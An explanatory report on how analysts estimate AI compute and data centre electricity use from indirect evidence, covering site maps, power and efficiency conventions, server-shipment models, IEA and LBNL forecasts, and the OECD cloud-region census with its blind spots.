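# How reliable are indirect measurements of AI compute and data centres?

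## What a map of AI compute measures and where errors enter

A data centre is one or more buildings that house computers and their power supplies and cooling. The computers in an AI data centre use chips specialised for artificial intelligence, either graphics processing units (GPUs), many of them from Nvidia, or custom designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). "AI compute" means these chips' capacity to do arithmetic. A map of AI compute lists the sites and estimates each one's power, chips, owner and user. The research group Epoch AI publishes one that covers 96 sites. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, runs its own satellite tracking. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of the most advanced sites more than tripled in 18 months.

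Grid planners want such maps because they need to know how much power a site will draw at its peak, and when. The IEA warns that this is often uncertain, since operators add servers gradually and often begin with a larger grid connection than they need. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), from a US policy group, argues that without better figures grid operators make cautious assumptions that raise costs for consumers. Officials who enforce export controls on advanced chips need to know where the chips are and who uses them, and a figure in megawatts helps them only a little.

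Industrial policy is a third reason to map AI compute. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, concluded in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) that no country had sufficient data on its national AI compute. Many had written AI strategies without checking whether they had the computing capacity to carry them out. Forecasters of AI progress also want this data, because the chips in place limit how much the computation used to train AI systems can grow. The computation needed to train modern systems has grown by a factor of hundreds of thousands since 2012, according to estimates the OECD cites.

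Analysts infer AI compute and data centre electricity use because almost nobody publishes the figures. Data centre operators are "loath to disclose" their electricity use, according to Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*. US utilities usually divide their sales only into residential, commercial, industrial and transport customers, so data centres are not shown separately. Companies that make custom AI chips typically report their revenue in aggregate. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) states that no source comprehensively measures data centres' energy use, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), and has proposed a survey to fill the gap. Even the owners of the equipment may not know how much compute they have, as 31% of respondents to a public OECD survey had no means of measuring it.

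### Power, energy and compute

Much of the confusion in this field comes from people quoting different quantities as a data centre's "size". IT power is the electrical power available to the computers, in megawatts (MW). Facility power adds cooling, power conversion and other overheads. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). Ordinary PUE divides the energy the whole facility used over some period by the energy its computers used. Peak PUE divides facility power capacity by IT power capacity, and tends to be slightly higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the companies such as Google and Amazon that run the largest data centres, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another value.

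Nameplate capacity is the maximum load that a site or machine is designed to carry. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) use the term for the IT load alone, while other people apply it to the whole facility. They add that a quoted "power capacity" may instead be the grid connection that the developer requested, which also covers cooling and a design margin. They put average use of these connections at around 50%, because of redundancy requirements and maintenance, but say that this figure is not well documented.

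Servers also tend to draw less power than their nameplate rating. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded the power that servers drew while training and fine-tuning AI models, then simulated a year at a data centre with 10 MW of IT power. The simulated load peaked at about 7.3 MW when every server was busy at once.

Load factor is average power draw divided by nameplate capacity. Some authors divide by peak load instead, and the results are not comparable. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructs one AI facility's hourly demand over 185 days, with an average of 55.83 MW and a load factor of 0.82 by the second method, which implies a peak of about 68 MW. If the facility's nameplate capacity were 90 MW, the same electricity use would give a load factor of 0.62 by the first method.

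A megawatt is a rate of energy use, so analysts multiply megawatts by a load factor and by the 8,760 hours in a year to get annual electricity use. They usually give the result in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a million megawatt-hours.

Even a chip count can be ambiguous, because "chip" can mean either a single GPU or a "superchip" containing several. Nvidia's GB200 superchip contains two B200 GPUs, and its NVL72 server holds 36 GB200s, or 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that when industry sources write of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Reading the figure as 50,000 superchips would double the estimated number of GPUs at the site.

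Chip counts are also hard to compare when the chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match a given set of chips in peak 8-bit operations per second. The peak for one H100 is 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Nvidia's data sheet shows twice that because it assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications by zero that doesn't benefit most workloads. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because most of the largest training runs use it, but running a finished model for users more often involves 4-bit numbers. H100e also leaves out a chip's memory and the network between chips. It is still a reasonable convention, since experts the OECD consulted found that no all-encompassing unit of AI compute was possible.

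Power and compute can rank the same sites differently. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest AI data centre by IT power in Epoch AI's figures, with 1,037 MW, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946 MW. Colossus 2 leads by compute, with 1.11 million H100e to New Carlisle's 0.82 million, because it has roughly 1,175 H100e per megawatt and New Carlisle has about 790.

### One site, many sizes

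Take a site with 100 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2 its facility power is 120 MW, and at 1.4 it is 140 MW. With a load factor of 70%, the annual electricity use in the smaller case is

120 MW × 0.70 × 8,760 hours = 735,840 MWh, or about 0.74 TWh,

and in the larger case about 0.86 TWh. All the following figures describe this one site.

| Quantity | Peak PUE of 1.2 | Peak PUE of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
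| IT power | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Facility power | 120 MW | 140 MW |
| Average load at a 70% load factor | 84 MW | 98 MW |
| Annual electricity use | 0.74 TWh | 0.86 TWh |
| Grid connection, if the site uses half of it on average | 168 MW | 196 MW |

A utility might therefore record a request for nearly 200 MW for a site that a chip analyst lists as 100 MW, without either being wrong. The site's compute is even less certain. It would hold about 79,000 H100e at New Carlisle's ratio of chips to power, and about 118,000 at Colossus 2's.

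The load factor matters as much as the PUE. Epoch AI gives 60% to 80% of capacity as the typical average draw. Across that range and the two PUEs, the site could use anywhere from 0.63 to 0.98 TWh a year. The highest estimate is more than 50% above the lowest, even though the site's IT power is known exactly. If the 70% load factor describes the computers alone, the right multiplier is ordinary PUE. At 1.09, Google's average across its data centres in 2025, the estimate falls to 0.67 TWh.

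### From finding a site to adding up a country

To build a map, an analyst finds a site, identifies it, estimates its power, infers its chips, assigns an owner and a user, and adds up the sites. Each step depends on the previous result being correct, so an early mistake carries through to the total.

Maps of AI compute can miss sites because finding them is haphazard. Epoch AI relies on company announcements, news, other databases, social media posts and sometimes luck. While looking for a Meta site in a business park in New Albany, its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres they had not known about. Small sites are the easiest to miss, and those below 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute. Epoch AI put its map's coverage at 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Its researchers inferred this figure by comparing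 the map with their separate estimate of total chip sales. Some of the gap is deliberate, since they mostly leave out sites that opened before 2024.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), by a Harvard-led team, catalogues 403 hyperscale data centres in the United States, 142 of them in Virginia. The team estimates that the Virginia sites use the equivalent of about 15% of the state's electricity sales. Grist reports that Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, attributes 28% of its own Virginia sales to data centres. The two percentages have different denominators, and Dominion counts every data centre, while the team counted only hyperscale sites it could verify. Even so, the catalogue probably undercounts the state's data centres as a whole by a substantial amount. Definitions alone can produce such a gap, because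 some analysts count only data centres that fill a whole building, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*.

Once analysts have a location, they can still misidentify what stands there. From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, apart from its rows of cooling units, backup generators and substation. The Harvard-led team checked vendors' address records against aerial images and warned that an address may belong to a different building on the same campus. Analysts can also find the right building but misidentify its equipment. When Epoch AI analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

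Conversion error enters when researchers estimate a site's power from something they can observe. The Harvard-led team used floor area where it had no capacity figure. Epoch AI mostly uses a cooling model, which estimates power from the type, number and size of a site's visible cooling units. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it lists a site at 100 MW, there is therefore a one in five chance that the true value is outside the range of 71 to 140 MW.

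Analysts rarely see the chips, so they usually infer them from the site's power, its owner and the date it opened, assuming that a company installs whatever it has recently bought. Epoch AI allows one quarter between sale and installation, and so assigns Nvidia's B200 to a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025. Outdated evidence is especially harmful at this step, because a site with the wrong opening date can be assigned the wrong generation of chip. It can also cause errors in the other steps, since developers change their plans after they file for permits and images go out of date. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* describes a facility whose average weekly load rose from 46 to 64 MW in about six months, so an accurate measurement from the start of that period would have been 28% too low by the end.

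A map can also be wrong about whose compute it shows. Amazon owns New Carlisle, and Anthropic uses it. Oracle runs the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI. These arrangements are public, but Epoch AI notes that deals for specific sites are often secret, and that its researchers sometimes do not know who uses a data centre or how much of it they use. Wrong attribution does not change the world total, but it can badly distort national totals. The OECD raises the harder question of whether compute counts as "domestic" when a foreign company owns it, or when a country's researchers use servers abroad through the cloud. Measurement cannot settle this, so governments have to choose a rule.

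The last error is double counting, which can occur when an analyst merges lists. One source may list a campus as a single site while another lists its buildings separately, perhaps under different company names. Epoch AI treats buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data centre if they are within roughly 10 km of each other, so anyone combining its list with a building-by-building one has to undo that grouping. National figures based on sales can also overlap. Smith and colleagues had only worldwide shipment figures for custom AI chips, and their central estimate for the United States counts all of them as American, although Google, for one, rents out time on its TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan. If a Dutch analyst then counted the chips in the Netherlands, the two national totals would both include those chips.

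### Scatter, bias and ground truth

How much errors affect a total depends on whether they share a direction. Scatter is error that falls randomly on either side of the truth, so much of it cancels in a sum. If the sites are of equal size and their errors are independent, the percentage error of the total is the typical error of a single site divided by the square root of the number of sites, so 96 sites that are each off by about 30% give a total off by about 3%. The error is larger on real maps because a few very large sites make up much of the total. The five largest of Epoch AI's 96 sites hold 3.9 of the 15.1 GW of IT power.

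Bias is error in one direction, and adding more sites does not reduce it. An analyst who applies a peak PUE of 1.2 where 1.4 is correct gets facility power 14% too low, however many sites the map covers. Missed sites always lower a total, and double counting always raises it. Conversion error can be scatter or bias. Miscounting a fan on one roof adds scatter, while a wrong coefficient in the formula shifts the estimate for every site that depends on it.

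The effect of errors depends on their direction, as a forecast by Smith and colleagues of US data centre electricity use in 2030 shows. Changing one assumption at a time moved their central estimate of 649 TWh by between 2% and 21%. Pushing every assumption to its extreme in the same direction gave a range from 20% below to 30% above that estimate. They think it unlikely that all the assumptions would be wrong in the same direction, and treat the wide range as a stress test.

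Detecting bias in the estimates requires ground truth, meaning a direct and trusted value to check them against, such as a meter reading or a confirmed equipment count. Each piece of ground truth checks only what it measures. A meter gives load and energy but not the number of chips, and a confirmed chip count gives compute but not who rents it. A permit that states the capacity of the cooling towers can test a cooling estimate, but the conversion from cooling to IT power needs a separate check. Epoch AI has found ground truth for cooling capacity in two cases and calls its estimates there near-perfect. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

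Agreement between several indirect estimates is weaker evidence than people often assume. Epoch AI's six sources for the power of Stargate Abilene range from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Some are direct reports and others are outputs of Epoch's own models. Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy value, but that is a judgement about the sources, and a meter reading could show it to be wrong.

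Some developers generate electricity on site, usually from natural gas, and the grid operator's meters may not record this behind-the-meter power. The IEA expects that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation may be supplying data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. At a site that runs on its own turbines, an accurate utility reading could still leave out most of the load.

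## Electricity estimates from server sales, 1999 to 2024

Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated in a *Forbes* article of 31 May 1999, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", that it took about a pound of coal to create, package, store and move two megabytes of data. The article's text is in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999), which records the argument that followed between Mills and Lovins, an energy researcher. The paper behind the article put the Internet's share of US electricity at 8% in 1998 and forecast 50% by 2008, according to RMI's summary of the exchange. Huber and Mills had prepared the paper for the Greening Earth Society, a group funded by a coal-centred power association.

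Jonathan Koomey, a scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), and four colleagues tested the claim in *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999), a memo to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They replaced Mills's assumptions about current use with measured data wherever they could, and found that some of his figures were more than ten times too high. According to the memo's abstract, the corrections cut his total by a factor of about eight, which would take the Internet's share from 8% to roughly 1%.

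In August 2000 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published Koomey's point-by-point reply to testimony that Mills had given Congress. This dispute covered all office, telecommunications and network equipment, including the electricity used to make it. Koomey's total was about 3% of US electricity, against the 13% that Mills claimed, according to *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, the laboratory's project page. Koomey also wrote that the claimed explosive growth in demand "simply does not show up in the data". Utilities meter the whole country's electricity use, so others can check a claim that one technology is about to use half of it.

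The claims continued after the refutation. In 2000 Huber and Mills wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the networks behind a Palm Pilot, a handheld organiser, used as much electricity as a refrigerator. Years later, Koomey's *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die* still listed documents related to the claims.

### Counting the machines

Koomey, Eric Masanet and their colleagues developed a "bottom-up" model, which estimates national electricity use from individual pieces of equipment. The model starts with sales because a server must be built and shipped before it can use electricity. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that LBNL used in 2024.

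The modellers first need shipments, the number of servers sold into US data centres each year. From these they work out the installed stock, the number of servers in operation. Nobody counts retired servers, so they assume a service life and remove each year's shipments when it ends:

stock this year = last year's stock + this year's shipments − shipments one service life ago

Shehabi and colleagues assume a server life of 4.4 years up to 2019, rising to 5.7 years by 2023. If shipments stayed constant at 3 million servers a year, the longer life would raise the stock by 30%, from 13.2 million to 17.1 million.

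Next comes the power that each server draws. A specification sheet gives rated power, the sum of every component's maximum, and servers rarely if ever reach it. For ordinary servers the modellers estimate the highest power that a machine draws in real work and the power that it draws when idle. They then place the average between the two according to utilisation, meaning how hard the server works on average as a share of its maximum:

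average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

The estimates assume that a two-processor server in 2023 draws at most 600 W, and 36% of that, or 216 W, when idle. At 20% utilisation, which is typical of a company's own server room, the server averages 293 W. At 50%, which is closer to a hyperscale data centre, it averages 408 W. The server at 50% does two and a half times as much work and uses 39% more power.

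Shehabi and colleagues chose 600 W over the 1,000 W or more that industry analysts had suggested and the roughly 750 W indicated by one benchmark database. They rejected both higher figures after finding that the servers in that database had about three times as many processor cores as the ones companies were mostly buying.

For AI servers, the estimates multiply rated power by the share of it that a busy server draws. Servers with eight H100 GPUs drew an average of 74% of rated power when measured during training, and the estimates use 70% to allow for lighter work. An idle AI server draws 20% of rated power. The last step is to multiply average power by the number of servers, convert the result to annual electricity use, add storage and network equipment, and multiply by PUE.

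The table applies these steps to 1,000 eight-GPU H100 servers, each rated at 10.2 kW. It uses a PUE of 1.145, which Smith and colleagues estimate for US facilities serving AI equipment in 2024. Inference means running a finished model for its users.

| Assumed use | Share of time busy | Average power per server | Electricity a year, with overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 6.1 kW | 61 GWh |
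| Inference, as assumed in 2024 | 40% | 4.1 kW | 41 GWh |
| Inference, as assumed for 2030 in the 2026 update | 20% | 3.1 kW | 31 GWh |

The hardware is the same in every row, but the highest result is twice the lowest, and sales data cannot show which row is right. Smith and colleagues lowered the inference figure because several industry experts told them that companies size their systems for peak demand and leave them underused the rest of the time. They add that there is still no verifiable data on this.

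A government can use a total built from server sales to estimate how much electricity the country's data centres use, but not to find out which counties they are in. Site inventories such as the Harvard-led one can help with that.

### Why data traffic misled people

Extrapolation takes much less work. The analyst takes an existing estimate for one year and applies a growth rate, often by multiplying data traffic by an assumed amount of electricity per unit of data. The main weakness is the assumption about how fast electricity use per unit of data falls.

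From 2005 to 2015 worldwide Internet traffic grew by more than 25% a year, while data centre electricity use grew by 3% a year, according to the IEA's *Energy for AI*. Over the decade traffic therefore rose more than ninefold and electricity use by about a third, so electricity use per unit of traffic must have fallen by nearly 18% a year. An analyst who had assumed a 10% annual fall would have forecast a 3.2-fold rise in electricity use, giving a 2015 total 2.4 times the actual figure.

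Bottom-up models avoid this problem because they don't use traffic data. If companies serve more users by running their existing servers harder, shipments stay flat and so does most of the estimate. That is roughly what happened in the United States, where, according to Shehabi and colleagues, shipments stayed between 2.8 and 3.4 million servers a year from the mid-2000s to 2016.

### From the 2007 report to the 2020 recalibration

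Forecasts based on installed equipment could still be unreliable. A 2007 US government report to Congress estimated that data centres used about 61 TWh of electricity in 2006, or 1.5% of the national total. Their use had roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005. The report projected that it would exceed 100 TWh by 2011 if efficiency trends at the time continued.

Koomey made a new estimate in 2011, that US data centres had used between 67 and 86 TWh in 2010. A steady climb from 61 TWh to 100 TWh would have reached about 90 TWh by 2010, above the top of his range.

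LBNL's next report to Congress, in 2016, estimated that data centres used 70 TWh in 2014, or 1.8% of US electricity. In its "Current Trends" scenario, use stayed constant up to 2020.

Data centre electricity use also flattened worldwide. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., *Science*, 2020) combined newer data on the servers in use, how companies ran them and the types of building that housed them. It estimates that global data centre electricity use rose from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) notes that the number of "compute instances", virtual machines running on physical servers, rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level over the same years. Electricity use per instance therefore fell by about 84%, or about a fifth each year.

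Three changes account for most of this. Virtualisation let one physical server do the work of several, overheads for cooling and power fell, and companies moved their computing from small server rooms to hyperscale sites. Masanet and colleagues were criticising the "oft-cited yet simplistic analyses" that showed data centre demand soaring over the same decade. The *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) from AGCI, a climate research institute, describes the earlier estimates of rapid growth as based on extrapolation.

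The 2020 article is strong evidence against traffic-based forecasts, but its own total of 205 TWh came from a model rather than from metered electricity use.

### What a shipment tracker supplies

The plateau ended in about 2017, when companies began to install enough GPU servers to raise the national total. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. They estimate that AI servers used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023, excluding cooling. Electricity use by ordinary servers also grew, to nearly 60 TWh.

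Nearly all of this relies on data LBNL obtained from the International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. IDC's quarterly server tracker supplied the number of servers shipped each year from 2003 to 2023, with forecasts to 2028, broken down by how many processors each server can hold. A separate IDC product gave GPU shipments by brand and model, and a third split them between training and inference. Omdia, another research firm, supplied the mix of servers with two, four and eight GPUs. LBNL made the other assumptions, about service life, power, utilisation, location and PUE.

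Outsiders cannot easily check a tracker, because it is a commercial product. Its shipment figures are also partly estimates. Smith and colleagues explain that analysts draw on reports from server makers and on data about chip factories and memory production. They often estimate revenue first, then divide it by an average selling price to get the number of units. If the assumed price is 10% too low, the unit count comes out 11% too high, and the electricity estimate includes power for the nonexistent chips in every year of their assumed lives.

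Some of the same firm's projections of AI chip shipments for 2030 fell by as much as half between the data behind the 2024 report and the data that Smith and colleagues used for the 2026 update. Projected revenue rose substantially during 2025, however, because the market was moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. A modeller who looked only at unit counts might have concluded that AI was slowing down.

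### Why the 2028 range is so wide

For 2028, Shehabi and colleagues give a range of 325 to 580 TWh, or 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity. They used two widely differing IDC forecasts of GPU shipments, the newer as the upper bound and the older as the lower bound. Using the older forecast amounts to assuming that the surge in AI activity in late 2024 would not last. They also varied the power that a busy AI server draws, from 60% to 80% of its rating, and the share of the year that it is busy. Cooling widened the range further, with a national average PUE between 1.15 and 1.35.

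The published ends of the range are easy to reproduce. In 2028 servers use 240 TWh in the low case and 380 TWh in the high case, and storage and networks add about 45 TWh to each:

(240 + 45) × 1.15 = 328 TWh
(380 + 45) × 1.35 = 574 TWh

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much electricity the servers use. With PUE fixed at 1.25, the total ranges from 356 to 531 TWh. With server use fixed at its midpoint and only PUE varying, it ranges from 408 to 479 TWh. The total would reach either end of the full range only if every assumption were off in the same direction, as with the extremes in the 2026 update, and neither end has a stated probability.

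Smith (2025), in her slides on the report, says that forecasts three to four years out can draw on chip orders already placed and facilities under construction, and that longer forecasts are "much more speculative". The 2028 figure is at the edge of that range.

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, 14% more than in 2023. That implies about 168 TWh for 2023, some 8 TWh (5%) below the 2024 report's figure. They attribute the revision mainly to lower reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 and to the new assumptions about inference. The small size of the revision is somewhat reassuring, but it only compares one run of the model with another. Nobody can say how accurate either estimate is until something like the survey the EIA has proposed produces measured totals.

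### How many independent estimates are there?

The literature is smaller than the number of published estimates suggests. In 2022, David Mytton and Masaō Ashtine reviewed 258 estimates in 46 publications from 2007 to 2021 and traced the 676 sources they cited. *How much energy do data centers use?*, a post by one of the two reviewers, concludes that only two research groups had credible global models, Masanet's and Ralph Hintemann's in Germany. The review also contained only one purely "top-down" study, meaning one based on measured or surveyed totals instead of equipment or growth rates. Shehabi and colleagues cite that count to explain their choice of method.

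Many of the other estimates are based on one another. Koomey's range for the world in 2010 was 203 to 272 TWh, with a midpoint just under 238 TWh. A 2012 industry report gave 237 TWh for 2011, and Corcoran and Andrae gave 237.4 TWh for 2010 in a 2013 paper. Both had averaged Koomey's bounds, so their agreement with his estimate does not confirm it.

The two credible groups also disagreed with each other. For 2020, Masanet's group estimated that data centres used 196 TWh worldwide, while Hintemann estimated 400 TWh. This roughly twofold gap seems a fair indication of how uncertain global totals were at the time. Bottom-up methods remove the worst extrapolation errors, but they do not guarantee accuracy, because disagreements remain about how many servers exist and how they are run.

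### The IEA's figures

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is now the most quoted source for global estimates. Its model also relies on server shipments. The key input is near-term industry projections, which the agency weighs against the outlook for demand and the limits on supply, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The agency runs several scenarios because it considers even today's consumption substantially uncertain. The publication gives 415 TWh for 2024, after growth of 12% a year over five years. Working backwards at that rate gives about 264 TWh for 2020, which is between Masanet's and Hintemann's figures but closer to Masanet's.

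In April 2026 the IEA estimated that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% from 2024, and projected 950 TWh for 2030. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November, projects 1,000 TWh for 2030 in the scenario that follows governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency expects AI-optimised facilities to account for about three quarters of the increase.

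The IEA also monitors 93 large AI sites by satellite. It infers that their potential capacity had reached 17 GW by September 2026 and will be about 50 GW once they are complete. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish news report citing the same publication, gives the capacity of all the world's data centres as about 120 GW. The satellite work therefore covers only a fraction of the total, and the rest must still be estimated from shipment data. As a rough check, 120 GW at full load would use 1,051 TWh a year, so 485 TWh implies an average load of 46%. That is close to the 50% that LBNL assumes for grid connections, but the capacity figure is about a year newer than the electricity figure, and the two may not define capacity in the same way.

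For US data centres in 2030, Smith and colleagues at LBNL give a central estimate of 649 TWh, about 50% more than the roughly 430 TWh they report for the IEA's 2025 projection. They describe the two methods as broadly consistent and attribute the gap to assumptions about shipments, though that is a large difference to come from one input.

### A good base year and a bad forecast

In 2010 Vereecken and colleagues estimated that the world's data centres used 255 TWh in 2008, and extrapolated to 993 TWh in 2020 by assuming growth of 12% a year. The 2008 figure was sensible, well inside the range that Koomey later gave for 2010. The 2020 forecast was two and a half times Hintemann's estimate for that year and five times Masanet's, because the assumed growth rate was too high.

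LBNL made the same kind of mistake in a bottom-up model. In 2007, Koomey estimated the power draw of the largest servers from the models then on sale. LBNL's 2016 report extended the trend at 7% a year for 13 years, reaching 20 kW in 2020, which implies a starting point of about 8.3 kW. Shehabi and colleagues now use 10 kW for every year, in line with the most powerful such machines on the market. The 2020 figure was therefore twice the current estimate, even though the starting point was, if anything, slightly low.

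The 2016 report's national projection erred in the other direction. Actual use in 2018 to 2020 was higher than in any of its scenarios, because none of them included the rise of AI. This happened even though its figure for 2014 was, if anything, too high, at 70 TWh compared with about 60 TWh in the 2024 report. The 2016 report had good data showing that efficiency had held use flat for most of a decade, but there was no way to tell from that data when the trend would end.

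The 2024 projection depends on growth in the same way. Starting from 176 TWh in 2023, growth of 13% a year gives about 325 TWh in 2028 and growth of 27% gives about 580 TWh, the two ends of LBNL's range. An exact measurement of 2023 use would have narrowed that range only slightly.

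## Counting cloud regions and official national totals, 2021 to 2026

By 2021 governments were paying for AI computing without knowing how much they already had. Karine Perset of the OECD's AI observatory said that some members were making large investments that were not necessarily well informed, according to VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs*. The OECD set up a task force to design a common measure. This was hard, according to an OECD overview note (2021), because people reach AI compute through public clouds, private clouds, workstations and phones, so a national total has to combine many kinds of provider and machine. Two years later the OECD reported that no country had adequate data on its own capacity.

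Researchers at Oxford then tried a much narrower count, of cloud "regions", using information anyone can look up. A region is a named location made up of one or more data centres, where a cloud provider rents out computing. Providers tell customers which chips each region offers.

### The Oxford census

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, listed every cloud region offered in October 2023 by three American providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). They took the lists from the providers' websites and customer interfaces, and located each region by the nearby city in its name.

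For each region, they recorded whether a customer could rent each of five Nvidia GPUs. Three were successive flagships: the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2023. The other two, the A800 and H800, were versions that Nvidia introduced for China in 2023 to get around US export limits. The US government soon extended the limits to cover them.

The census found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the five GPUs. The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip on offer. The "Compute North" is the 17 countries, counting the United States and China, with at least one region renting out A100s or H100s, the chips most useful for training. The "Compute South" is the 13 countries with nothing better than the V100, which is slow for training but adequate for running finished models.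 Every other country is in the "Compute Desert", including nine, such as Norway, Spain and the United Arab Emirates, that had cloud regions without any of these GPUs.

The categories are meant to show what a government can regulate. A Compute North country could require an audit before anyone trains a model on its territory, while a Compute South country could mostly control which finished models run there.

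### From a census to an OECD indicator

The OECD adopted the method in a working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which extends the count to nine providers. These providers account for over 70% of world spending on public cloud services, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. The OECD argues that the data are public, reliable and cheap to collect, and that others can check them. It also argues that public clouds matter more to policy than their size suggests, because small companies and universities can use them.

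The country results in that summary still come from the 2023 census. Thirteen OECD members had chips suitable for training, four more had chips suitable only for running models, and the other 21 had neither. The summary also counts 101 regions in OECD countries. By coincidence, the number of regions worldwide that offered GPUs was also 101, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

For the online version of the indicator, the OECD now collects the data automatically by querying the providers' programming interfaces. It counts "availability zones", the smaller units that make up a region, and sorts chips into four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train models, Tier 2 chips can fine-tune them, Tier 3 chips can only run them, and Tier 4 chips are not useful for AI. Each zone gets the tier of its best chip. The results are each country's shares of zones by tier. The list of chips now includes Google's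 TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which the census had left out.

The two versions do not form a time series. A country's count can rise just because each of its regions contains several zones. The online version covers seven providers and does not yet include Huawei, so countries where Huawei has regions can appear to lose capacity. The OECD advises caution in comparing versions.

### What a catalogue leaves out

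A region counts as one however many chips it holds. By this measure, China led the United States in 2023 by 27 GPU regions to 22, and Singapore led the United Kingdom by five to two. Yet *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites a Synergy Research Group estimate that the United States holds about 54% of the world's compute capacity. Amazon's 1,037 MW site at New Carlisle would add at most one region to the count. The tiers do little to correct this, because a zone with a few A100s gets the same Tier 1 label as a zone with thousands of newer B300s.

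Partly to make up for this weakness, Lehdonvirta and his co-authors interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud providers. None would or could say how many GPUs any region had, but they generally agreed that American regions probably held more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors conclude that adding quantities would strengthen the pattern they found. That seems right for the American lead, but it doesn't help rank, say, France against Japan, which each had as many regions with A100s as with V100s.

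Catalogues also show what is for rent, which can be very different from what is installed. The census missed Meta's private clusters, although Mark Zuckerberg had announced an investment in 340,000 H100s and A100s. It excluded Google's TPUs "for logistical reasons", though the authors think TPUs make up a significant fraction of all AI compute. The authors also note that companies sometimes open old private clusters to customers, so a census can record new AI compute in a country where nobody has installed new chips.

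A country's category can greatly understate its compute, as Finland's does. Its one cloud region offered none of the five GPUs, so under the census's rule the country falls in the Compute Desert. But LUMI, a publicly funded European supercomputer in the Finnish town of Kajaani, has 11,912 GPUs made by Nvidia's competitor AMD. The census did not count them because LUMI is not a commercial cloud and does not use Nvidia chips. The census also leaves out smaller commercial providers. It found no GPU regions in Russia or Iran, but it would have missed any GPUs that local companies there rent out.

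The most misleading result is probably the one for China. None of its cloud regions offered H100s, and the paper presents this as a sign that US export controls appear to have worked. But one of its own informants argued that any smuggled chips would probably be in private clusters, since a cloud provider that openly advertised them could lose its supply of legal Nvidia chips. The providers' catalogues would look the same whether the controls had kept H100s out of China or only out of public view, so independent estimates of China's chips have to use other evidence.

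The census may also have missed some A800s. It found none, but the OECD later listed the A800 among the chips that providers offer. Nvidia could no longer sell the chip to China by late 2023, so Chinese providers probably already had A800s when the researchers looked. However, the providers may not have offered them until later.

These are mostly problems with using the count to measure capacity. The method is much better at showing whether a company or university can rent a modern AI chip inside a given country from a major provider. This question needs only a yes-or-no answer, and private clusters are irrelevant to it.

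### Location and legal control

The census assumes that a country can regulate the compute on its territory. Richardson and colleagues criticise this assumption because the operator's home country may also have a legal claim. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors had already said that they did not consider providers' nationality, and that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American agencies demand data from US companies wherever the data centre is. All six providers in the census are American or Chinese, so all 52 GPU regions in other countries had a foreign operator.

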